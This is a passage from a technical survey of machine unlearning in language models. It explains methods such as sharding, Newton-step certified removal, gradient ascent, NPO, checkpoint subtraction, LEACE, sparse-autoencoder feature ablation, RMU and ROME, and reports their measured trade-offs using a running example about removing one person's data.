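Two problems limit how much we can rely on the measure. The random requests matched the others in size but not in how much the model forgot, which could explain part of the contrast. The overlap also depends on the prompt. For thirty pairs of entities, it was 0.9996 when the prompts contained only the names, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with about 0.13 for control pairs. Still, Li and colleagues show that overlap among activations can be a warning sign of real damage, though it doesn't prove that two entities share weights.

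A gentler removal does not solve the problem. In one test, one pass of training lowered the score of the requested entities by 0.033 and that of the unrequested ones by 0.066. After eight passes, the scores had fallen by 0.800 and 0.855. Repairing the damage afterwards worked better, but it also restored some of what the developer had removed, raising the requested entities' score by as much as 0.291.

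### Facts that other facts imply

The opposite problem is that a removed fact can sometimes be deduced from the facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A developer removes this fact, but the model still retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who gets these two facts out of the model can work out the removed one.

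Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows, $U$ the set that a method removes and $\Omega(K \setminus U)$ everything that follows from the remaining facts under given rules. Wu and colleagues call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U)$$

In the example, the developer must remove the target and either the father or the husband. Each of these pairs is a minimal set, meaning that restoring any member would make the target recoverable again. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method has removed, using the set for which that share is highest. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2.

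Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then removed one fact at a time. At a recall of at least 0.8, the best accuracy any removal method reached was 0.77, so properly removing one fact also damaged almost a quarter of the others. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. Other family relationships were damaged more than birthplaces and jobs, which would be expected if the model represents family relationships in similar ways.

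Their rules don't always hold in real life. For example, they treat a husband's child as his wife's child, which is wrong for stepchildren. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore allow for uncertain inferences and for facts that the model holds with low confidence. A model made to "forget" that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still contain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei and colleagues collect such supporting facts from the treated model and use a stronger model to judge how strongly they imply the target. They found that even low-confidence facts could be enough to infer a target.

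### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

The successor to this work, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looks for the smallest sacrifice that will prevent the inference. Their example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from both being children of Arthur and Molly. They search the model for chains of facts that lead from one end of the target to the other, discard those that do not really imply it, and then choose the set of facts $C$ that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost:

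$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

The penalty $u(t)$ for removing fact $t$ is the model's confidence in that fact. Suppose the model has confidence 0.7 that Ada succeeded Nils Berg, 0.6 that Berg was mayor, 0.5 that he chaired the council, and 0.9 that the mayor always chairs the council. Breaking each chain at its weakest fact would remove two facts about Berg, for a total penalty of 1.1. Removing the fact that Ada succeeded him breaks both chains for a penalty of 0.7.

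The model's confidence in a fact is a crude measure of how much damage removing it would do, though. If the model were unsure that mayors chair councils, the method might remove that fact, although it helps answer questions about every mayor. The developer should set a higher penalty for removing such general facts.

Wang and colleagues removed 100 facts about the Harry Potter books from two recent models. With gradient ascent as the removal method, the results were as follows, where 1 is the best possible score:

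| What the developer removes | Chains broken, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen3.5-27B | Chains broken, Gemma 4 31B | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the targets | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

The perfect score for Gemma means little, because the treated model no longer gave its original answer to any nearby question and scored zero on a reasoning test. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Surprisingly, the first row shows that removing only the targets broke most of the chains in Qwen, although the developer had not asked to remove the supporting facts. Either the removal also affected those facts, or many of the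 100 targets supported one another.

The cut with the least estimated damage is a reasonable compromise for a short list of targets, but it works less well as the list grows. In Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The search also misses some chains, which therefore can't be cut.

A developer also needs to test several kinds of inference. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds of question that require a removed fact without stating it. One asks on which continent a person held citizenship, which a model can answer only by first identifying the country. With one removal method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 64% of its accuracy on such chains but only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. With RMU, it lost 22% on direct questions and 88% on questions that combine several conditions. An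 indirect question is therefore not always the harder test.

### The argument from generalisation

A broader claim, made on AI safety forums, is that strong generalisation is incompatible with removing arbitrary sets of facts. If a model can reason and knows A and B, which together imply C, a developer has only three ways to remove C. The developer can remove A or B, which takes out more than intended, or disable the model's reasoning, which makes it useless. The third option is to stop the reasoning in this one case, which is unlikely to work well because networks tend to learn simple rules, not rules with arbitrary exceptions.

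Models do draw such conclusions. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on scattered hints about an unnamed city. A model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, with no hints in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased. The ability was less reliable in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), where GPT-4o used facts about invented chatbots to infer which of them had written certain examples in its training data. GPT-4o succeeded for some behaviours but not others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not succeed for any. Those are older models, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

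The argument is right about some sets of facts. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, a developer can remove a set $F$ and keep everything else only if nothing in $F$ follows from the rest:

$$F \cap \Omega(K \setminus F) = \varnothing$$

With three facts and the single rule that A and B imply C, seven of the eight possible sets pass this test, and only C alone fails. If any two of the facts implied the third, removing any single fact would fail, but removing two or all three would still work. The more implications there are among the facts, the fewer sets a developer can remove exactly. A developer can still exactly remove isolated facts, such as Ada's phone number, which no other fact implies.

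The strength of the model's reasoning matters less than the argument suggests. Someone who gets A and B from a weak model can infer C themselves, so disabling or patching the model's reasoning would not keep C secret. The only protection is to remove A or B, and that works only if the one removed is not easy to find elsewhere.

The argument also does not depend on how networks store knowledge. A model retrained from scratch without any statement of C could infer it from A and B just as well, and so could a person who had read A and B. The argument is therefore not evidence that entangled weights make removal infeasible. If Ada asks the developer to undo the effect of the forty news pages, a model that infers her office from council minutes may match the reference model exactly. If she wants nobody to learn from the model that she was mayor, the developer has to remove the effect of the minutes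 too. The developer has to find out which she means before counting the loss of supporting facts as damage.

### Checks for Ada's office

The developer should first list what must survive, including other facts about Ada, the previous mayor, the mayors of other towns and what mayors do in general. The list should also include a random sample of unrelated people, places and companies, because a list based only on meaning would miss the kind of damage that Li and colleagues found. The developer should then use several kinds of prompt to measure the overlap between Ada's name and each name on the list, which takes little computing. A high overlap is a reason to write more questions about that entity.

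The developer next looks for supporting facts by prompting the model for facts about Ada and tracing the chains of inference that lead to "mayor". Ada can then choose which fact to remove from each chain. She may not mind losing the fact that she succeeded Berg, but may want to keep the fact that she founded the library. The developer can use questions of several logical forms to check whether the search has missed an obvious chain.

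None of these measurements can replace a trial removal on a copy of the model. Removing a single fact takes little compute, and the developer can repeat the trial with a random fact of the same kind as a control. Suppose the share of correct answers about other mayors falls from 90% to 84% after removing Ada's office, and to 88% after removing another person's birthplace. Two of the six points lost then come from using the method at all, and four come from what the fact about Ada's office shares with facts about other mayors. All six points are damage, because training the model without the forty pages about Ada would hardly change what it knows about other mayors.

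### Checks for biology

Removing biology from a model can legitimately make it somewhat worse at medicine, and the developer needs to estimate how much. Wybitul and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without the biology articles and used its loss on biology to decide when to stop a removal. A developer can also use small models like this to estimate the expected rise in loss on medicine. Suppose the loss on medical texts is 2.50 for a small model trained on everything, 2.60 for one trained without biology, and 2.75 for the first model after biology is removed. Of the 0.25 rise, 0.10 comes from not knowing biology and 0.15 is damage. The split may be different in a large model, so it is only a rough guide. If the safety staff have a written policy that medicine must stay as good as before, the whole 0.25 counts against the removal.

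The developer should then make a trial removal with each candidate method and plot the damage to each subject against its distance from the target, starting with virology and moving through immunology and general medicine to subjects such as tennis. The questions on medicine and chemistry must stay out of the data used to protect the model during removal, or they will test only whether the model kept what it was trained to preserve. If the developer has several versions of the model, the measures of separation can help the developer choose the one in which biology is most distinct.

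Checking whether a model can infer what was removed is harder when a whole subject was removed. No one can list all the facts in medicine and chemistry that would help the model rebuild what it lost, and even 200 targets were difficult for the best search so far. The safety staff can choose a sample of the answers they most want to prevent and have specialists judge whether the model could still work them out from what it knows after the removal. If it could, the staff must decide whether to remove some of that medicine and chemistry too or accept that the model can still infer those answers.

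## Removing the effect of particular training examples

A developer with a list of examples to remove can always retrain the model without them. The result is correct by definition, because it is the reference model, and the developer needs no theory of how the network stores its knowledge. But removing one forum post from 15 trillion tokens of training text means processing almost all of them again, and further requests may each require another retraining. Methods that need less computation either organize training so that a deletion requires repeating less of it, or estimate the retrained weights from the existing ones.

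### Training on separate shards

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and they vote on every answer. To delete an example, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model. The other models were not trained on the example, so they can stay as they are.

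cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post about the method, compares the cost for a million training examples. Full retraining after one deletion uses 999,999 examples, while retraining one of ten shards uses 99,999. With $S$ shards, a single deletion is $S$ times cheaper.

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If $K$ requests arrive together and fall on the shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

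$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

With ten shards, ten deletion requests affect 6.5 shards on average and thirty affect 9.6, so almost everything must be retrained. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Handling the requests one at a time takes no less computation, since ten separate deletions already require processing about a million examples.

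Bourtoule and colleagues also divide each shard into slices. Training starts with one slice and adds the others in turn, and the developer saves the weights before adding each one. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the weights saved just before its slice was added and retrains from there without it. Compared with retraining the whole shard, this saves nothing if the example is in the first slice and is $(R+1)/2$ times faster if it is in the last of $R$ slices, or 25.5 times faster with 50 slices. Averaged over all slices, it takes $(2R+1)/3R$ of the time needed to retrain the shard, so slicing saves only about a third of the time when $R$ is large.

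The method also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting each shard's model from one already trained on other data cut such losses to about two points, but the developer then can't delete anything that the starting model learned.

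A sharded ensemble can still reveal a training record before the record is deleted. Suppose nine of ten models give each possible next digit of Ada's phone number a probability of 0.1, while the tenth has memorised the number. Averaging their predictions gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.19 and every other digit about 0.09. Greedy decoding would therefore produce the number until the developer retrained the tenth model without it.

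### Certified removal by a Newton step

Influence functions estimate how the weights would change without an example. Certified removal uses the same calculation to edit the model, and adds a guarantee about the result. Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the total loss on all the data, and $z$ the example to remove. At $w^*$ the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the gradients of the remaining ones add up to $-\nabla L(z, w^*)$. Newton's method fits a parabola to the remaining loss at this point and jumps to its minimum:

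$$w^{-} = w^* + H^{-1} \nabla L(z, w^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining examples. If a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ for each example $x$, the best weight is the average of the data, which is 4 for the examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. To remove the 10, the developer calculates its gradient, $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian for the other four examples, $H = 4$. The new weight is $4 - 6/4 = 2.5$, exactly the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

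The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola. For other losses, it leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues, whose method Bourtoule and colleagues discuss, mask this error with random noise, much as in differential privacy. This guarantees a limit on how well anyone could tell the edited model from a retrained one.

Proving such a limit requires knowing how large the error can be. This is possible if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and its curvature stays above zero in every direction and changes only gradually. Retraining then leads to a single predictable minimum, $H$ has an inverse, and the parabola fits the loss well near $w^*$. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions.

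The Newton step for removing a training example assumes that the gradient was zero when training ended, but deep networks usually stop training before that point. The step also becomes very large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and it points uphill in directions where the curvature is negative. For example, if the loss on the remaining examples has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of −0.1, the Newton step is +10, which increases the loss. Retraining without the example may also end at a different minimum.

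Guo and colleagues therefore certify a simple model placed on top of a deep network. They train the deep network on public data, which the certificate does not cover, or with differential privacy. If Ada's number is in the deep network's weights, certifying the top layer does not remove it. Researchers are trying to extend certification to nonconvex losses; *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites one such method, Rewind-to-Delete, from 2025.

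### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Most methods for deep networks give up the guarantee and simply train the model to do worse on the forget set. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, write their common form as

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\left(\lambda \nabla L_R(w_{t-1}) - \nabla L_F(w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set, $L_R$ is the loss on a retain set, and $\eta$ is the step size. In Ada's case, the developer runs the model on the forum post, computes the gradient of the loss on her number, and moves the weights in the direction that raises this loss. The same step also lowers the loss on the retain set, weighted by $\lambda$. The developer repeats this until the model no longer produces the number. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is plain gradient ascent, which often badly damages the rest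 of the model.

Gradient ascent never settles, because the loss it increases has no upper limit. It also pushes harder as a token becomes less likely. If a token has probability $p$, its loss is $-\log p$, and the push on its score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.1 at $p = 0.90$ and 0.999 at $p = 0.001$, so the push is about ten times stronger at the lower probability, when the model has already stopped predicting the token.

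Negative preference optimisation adds a brake. Its name comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers; here there are only rejected ones. The developer minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the model gave the text before the removal, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Each step has the same direction as in gradient ascent, but a different size, which depends on $r = p/p_0$:

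$$\text{size relative to gradient ascent} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ is 1 and the two methods are identical. When the probability of Ada's number has fallen from 0.90 to 0.001, the factor is 0.002 for $\beta = 1$, so the process has almost stopped, but it is still 0.67 for $\beta = 0.1$.

Neither formula contains the probability that the reference model would give. For Ada's number, that probability is 0.001, but the developer could easily push the model's probability down to one in a billion. Her number would then rank last among the 1,000 possible endings, and anyone who tried them all could identify it as the least likely. For one news page about her office, the probability should fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. A few steps of ascent would probably lower it too far, which would also make the model worse at the other thirty-nine pages because they state the same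 fact.

### Subtracting the change from a saved model state

Developers usually save the weights at intervals during training, in case of a crash. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use these saved states to estimate what the unwanted data did to the model. They take a state $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the data, train it briefly on the forget set to get $\theta_1$, and subtract the difference from the final model $\theta_D$:

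$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_D - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. If there is a retain set, the method also trains $\theta_0$ on a sample of it in the same way and adds a multiple of the resulting difference.

Earlier work computed the difference from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a poor estimate because the final model has already learned the data. The size of the gradient fits that explanation. A model that already gives Ada's digits a probability of 0.90 has little left to learn from the post, so its gradient is much smaller than that of a model that gives them a probability of 0.001.

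They taught OLMo-2-7B about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then tested whether the method could remove 20 of them. Another model judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the reference model's answer or a wrong one. In the table, 1 is the best score.

| Model or method | True answer gone | Answer matches the reference model | Other authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
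| Reference model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| State saved just before the authors | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| State saved about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Difference computed from the final model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

RMU has the best scores for forgetting and keeping, but it almost never answers as the reference model would, because it often refuses. A refusal could reveal that an author was on the list. The model state saved just before training on the authors matches the reference model much more often, though still on fewer than half of the questions.

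The method did better at undoing false information. After Llama 3.1 8B had trained on documents with errors about well-known people and other entities, its accuracy on questions about them was 44.3%, compared with 64.8% for the reference model. Subtraction from a saved state raised it to 64.0%, while negative preference optimisation raised it to only 48.5%.

A third test, on four books, shows that removal can look complete when it isn't. After negative preference optimisation, OLMo-2-7B reproduced the books no better than the reference model did, but its score on a membership inference test was still 1.00, the same as before. The reference model scored 0.45. The model treated with the nearest saved state scored 0.37, which is somewhat too low and suggests that this method removed slightly too much.

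These benchmarks add the unwanted data at the end of training. Rezaei and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 20 million further tokens before the removal, and the method still worked. This only partly reassures Ada, because trillions of tokens might follow a forum post from the middle of a training run. The developer also has to know when the post first appeared in training and to have kept a copy of the model from before then.

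### When the list is incomplete

Even perfect retraining removes only the effect of the examples identified for removal. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some are missed. The researchers put a small white pattern in the corner of 500 of the 50,000 training images in the standard CIFAR-10 collection and labelled them all as the same class. The trained model then assigned any image with the pattern to that class. When the developer had found fewer than 80% of the altered images, retraining without the ones found did not help. A hundred remaining images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to preserve the effect.

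A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the effect of one kind of bad training data when only 10% of the bad images had been identified. It shrinks the weights that matter unusually more to the identified images than to the rest of the data. However, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by about nine percentage points, and the method failed completely when the bad data were cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats.

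Goel and colleagues traced the difference to the weights. A few had high ratios for the white pattern, up to about 800, while none reached 200 for the mislabelled animals. A feature stored in a few weights can thus be easier to remove than one would expect from the listed examples, and a feature spread across many weights may not be removable this way. For the white pattern, the method that did not exactly remove the examples worked better, because the developer wanted to remove a behaviour.

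Copies cause the same problem in text. Liu and colleagues retrained models after deleting certain passages from the training data, but the models could still complete some of them. When the researchers looked for the source of some of these completions, they found near-duplicates every time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many software licences and other boilerplate among the passages another model had memorised, and such text exists in many slightly different versions.

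A stricter filter removes much more of the training data. Deleting only exact copies of the 50-token passages removed 0.05% of it. The strictest filter that Liu and colleagues used deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the passages. It prevented nearly all the completions but removed 31% of the data, much of which presumably had nothing to do with the passages.

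They also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. They made up to 2,000 versions of a recent article or post, replacing tokens with random ones at different places in each. Even with half the tokens replaced, a model with only half a billion weights learned to complete the original word for word. Copies with random capitalization were also enough to learn from. A search for exact matches can miss all such copies. For Ada's number, the developer should at least search for the digits with and without spaces, hyphens and the country code.

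### When requests keep coming

A company that accepts deletion requests will get more than one. Shi and colleagues applied five approximate methods repeatedly to image classifiers, removing either a random 1% of the training images or a whole class with each request. For random images, accuracy on the forget set after the last request was on average about 33.2% higher than after a single request with the same methods. For whole classes, three methods became less effective over time. The other two removed each new class well, but the models began to recognize earlier classes again. With one method, the model regained most of the classes removed in requests 35 to 60, although it had not been trained on them again.

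They attribute this to the requests pushing the weights in similar directions. In a simplified linear model, each removal by gradient ascent multiplies the weights' component along a shared direction by at least $1 + \rho$, where $\rho > 0$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the component grows at least elevenfold after fifty requests. To keep the weights from growing without limit, later updates must either avoid the shared direction, which weakens forgetting, or push back along it, which undoes earlier removals. The theorem proves only the growth, but the measured updates became smaller and turned away from the shared direction as forgetting got worse, which supports the rest of the explanation.

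The results for random images are hard to interpret. A model retrained without a random 1% of its images would still recognise most of them, just as it recognises new ones, so high accuracy on the removed images does not necessarily mean that the removal failed. The results for whole classes are more convincing, because a model that had never seen a class could not name it. Shi and colleagues expect similar problems in language models but did not test any.

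Retraining avoids the problem because each run starts from scratch. A developer using an approximate method could return to the original model for each new request and remove all the examples requested so far together, but would have to keep a model trained on all the data it had promised to delete.

### What the weights can prove

Suppose the developer tells Ada that the new model never trained on her post. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the developer cannot prove this from the weights, because different data can lead to the same weights. Even a full training log, with the data and saved weights for every step, would not prove it.

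Their argument rests on the fact that models usually learn from batches, averaging the gradients of many examples. If single gradients have a total variance of $\sigma^2$ around their mean, the average over a batch of $b$ examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/b$, and the probability that it lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000, so large batches produce nearly the same step whichever examples they contain. A dishonest developer can look for a batch without Ada's post that gives almost the same step as the original batch, and record it in the log instead. An auditor who repeats the step has to allow for small differences between computers, and so accepts the false entry.

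Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the unwanted image and kept the batch that gave the training step closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by only about $10^{-6}$. They note that other ways of checking a log might detect the forgery.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that comparing weights cannot define removal, because different training data can produce the same weights. A developer can only claim to have run a suitable algorithm, which outsiders must be able to audit. This argument shows that weights cannot prove removal, but it is a weaker objection to the definition. The definition compares the model with a reference model from a specified training procedure, which draws its batches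 at random. Choosing batches to imitate a deleted post is a different procedure, so the definition still rules it out, even if nobody can detect it from the training log. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that different data can produce the same weights, and therefore relied on the training algorithm as evidence.

Most replies accept the need for some kind of audit. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) includes a certificate in its definition of an unlearning algorithm and says that test results alone are not enough. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses sharded training, in which each example affects only a few small models, so there is less retraining to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that outsiders generally cannot audit a comparison with a retrained model, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead. Such a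 test can't establish which data the developer used, but it may tell the person making the request what they want to know.

### Ada's number and one news page

The new model's behaviour is useful evidence of whether Ada's phone number was removed. If the model still gives the number a probability of 0.90, a log is not convincing evidence that the developer removed every copy. After a correct retraining, her number should be about as probable as any other possible ending. That result would show that this prompt no longer reveals her number, but it would not prove that the developer retrained the model.

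A newspaper that withdraws one of the forty pages about her office cannot use this test to check whether the page's effect was removed. The correct change is so small that two training runs on identical data could easily differ by more, so a developer who did nothing would also pass. The sensible course is to delete the page from the stored training data, leave the current weights alone, and keep a record that an auditor can use to confirm that the next model was trained without it.

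## Removing a fact or concept by changing features and weights

Retraining and careful records do little to help remove biology from a model, because nobody can list all the relevant pages. A developer can instead collect a few thousand texts about biology, look for activations or weights that the model uses across them, and change those.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which changes a model's activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It can detect biology, for example, only if these totals differ between biology texts and other texts.

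The method relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can beat one that gives the same answer for every text if, and only if, the two groups of texts have the same average activations. The "if" half holds because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activations. With the usual convex loss functions, the average loss over a group is at least as high as the loss for its average output. So if both groups have the same average activations, a classifier that gives that average output for every text does at least as well.

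LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula comes down to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one text, $\mu$ is the average over all texts, $d$ is the difference between the averages of the two groups, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. LEACE projects out the single direction $d$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ affects how much LEACE subtracts from each text's activations by giving little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot.

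Suppose each text has only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9, and that $d = (1, 1)$. An ordinary projection, like the one that collapsed the pentagon onto a line, changes the activations by an average squared distance of 5. LEACE also makes the averages equal, but it changes the activations by only 1.8.

In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Linear classifiers could then only guess the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Applying LEACE to every layer shows how much a model depends on a concept. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Since the eraser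 only multiplies and adds, a developer could make the change permanent by merging it into the weights that read the edited activations.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the rest of the network can act as one. Suppose the activations along some direction are 0 for ordinary texts, and −1 or 1 equally often for biology texts. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the direction unchanged. But two neurons, one that activates when the value is above 0.5 and one that activates when it is below −0.5, can together detect every biology text. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without ruining the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

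Even a linear reader can sometimes detect a concept after erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. They also show that a concept can remain detectable within a subgroup. In their example, a hospital shares a model's activations for chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

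He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two properties are associated. If a linear classifier can still detect the diagnosis from the activations, a linear classifier can also detect the tube, either overall or within at least one diagnosis. Biology and medicine are also associated, so if a developer erases biology with LEACE and medicine stays linearly readable, a linear classifier can still find traces of biology among the medical texts, the non-medical texts or both.

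### Switching off a feature

LEACE needs texts that someone has labelled as biology or not. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

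The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $h'$ is a sum of the directions of the active features plus a constant. To switch a feature off, a researcher sets its entry in $f$ to zero, rebuilds the activations and lets the model continue. If the feature represents only pathogens, the later layers should process the text as if it had nothing to do with pathogens.

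Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tried this on facts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Switching off one highly active feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as switching off one neuron. They also used features to erase private facts, with more success and less damage than methods based on neurons. The 60% figure doesn't measure how many other answers depend on the same feature. A feature for mayors, for example, would be used in answers about every mayor.

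A large drop in one kind of output can also be misleading. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), researchers suppressed a single feature for French in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were intact. The researchers conclude that such interventions change what a model tends to write but leave its knowledge in place.

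French may be an extreme case, because a single feature could plausibly control which language the model writes in, whereas understanding French depends on thousands of words. Knowledge of biology is more like knowing those words than like choosing a language. If a developer switches off a feature for pathogens and the model stops writing about them, the developer should therefore check whether it can still summarise a paper on pathogens or answer multiple-choice questions about them.

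### Misdirecting activations and moving weights

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, also targets activations, but it does so by training the weights. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_w(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_w(x) - h_{w_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

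$F$ is the forget set and $R$ the retain set. $h_w(x)$ is the activations at one chosen layer when the model has weights $w$, and $w_0$ are the original weights. $u$ is a random direction, and the constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector $cu$. Minimising the first term pushes the activations for every biology text towards this meaningless vector. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for retained texts close to their original values.

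Once the training has worked, the later layers receive nearly the same input for a virus as for an enzyme, so the model can't answer questions about either. A model that had never seen biology would instead treat the text as unfamiliar and guess. This difference may be why RMU matched the reference model so rarely when Rezaei and colleagues tested it on fictitious authors. The later layers also keep their original weights, so whatever they contain about biology remains.

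Weight divergence regularisation is much less selective. It rewards the model for moving away from its original weights, in any direction, as long as it still does well on the retain set. A simple form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = L_R(w) - \lambda \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the reward for distance. A developer can add a term that raises the loss on the forget set. The attraction of this method is that a model far from its original weights may be harder to bring back.

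The curvature of the retain loss $L_R$ determines which knowledge the training destroys. Suppose $L_R$ is at its minimum and has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction. Moving the weights a distance $s$ in that direction raises $L_R$ by $\kappa s^2/2$ and lowers the other term in the training loss by $\lambda s^2$. If $\kappa$ is greater than $2\lambda$, the weights stay where they are. If it is smaller, they keep moving until the developer stops the training. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4, so the weights move in a direction with curvature 0.1 but not in one with curvature 1.

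Merullo and colleagues found that memorised text and rare facts depend heavily on flat directions. Weight divergence would therefore probably erase many rare facts missing from the retain set, whatever their subject. This would fit the heavy damage to unrelated subjects that Wybitul and colleagues found with this method.

### Rewriting a single fact

Fact editing has a far smaller target. Its best-known early method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first used a technique called causal tracing to look for where a model retrieves a fact. They disturbed the model's input at the subject's name until it could no longer give the right answer, then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The results pointed to the neurons in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

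ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these layers as a memory. For a key $k$, such as the activations that "Ada Lindqvist" produces, it returns a value $Wk$, which carries facts about her to later layers. To make the memory return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, ROME changes the matrix to

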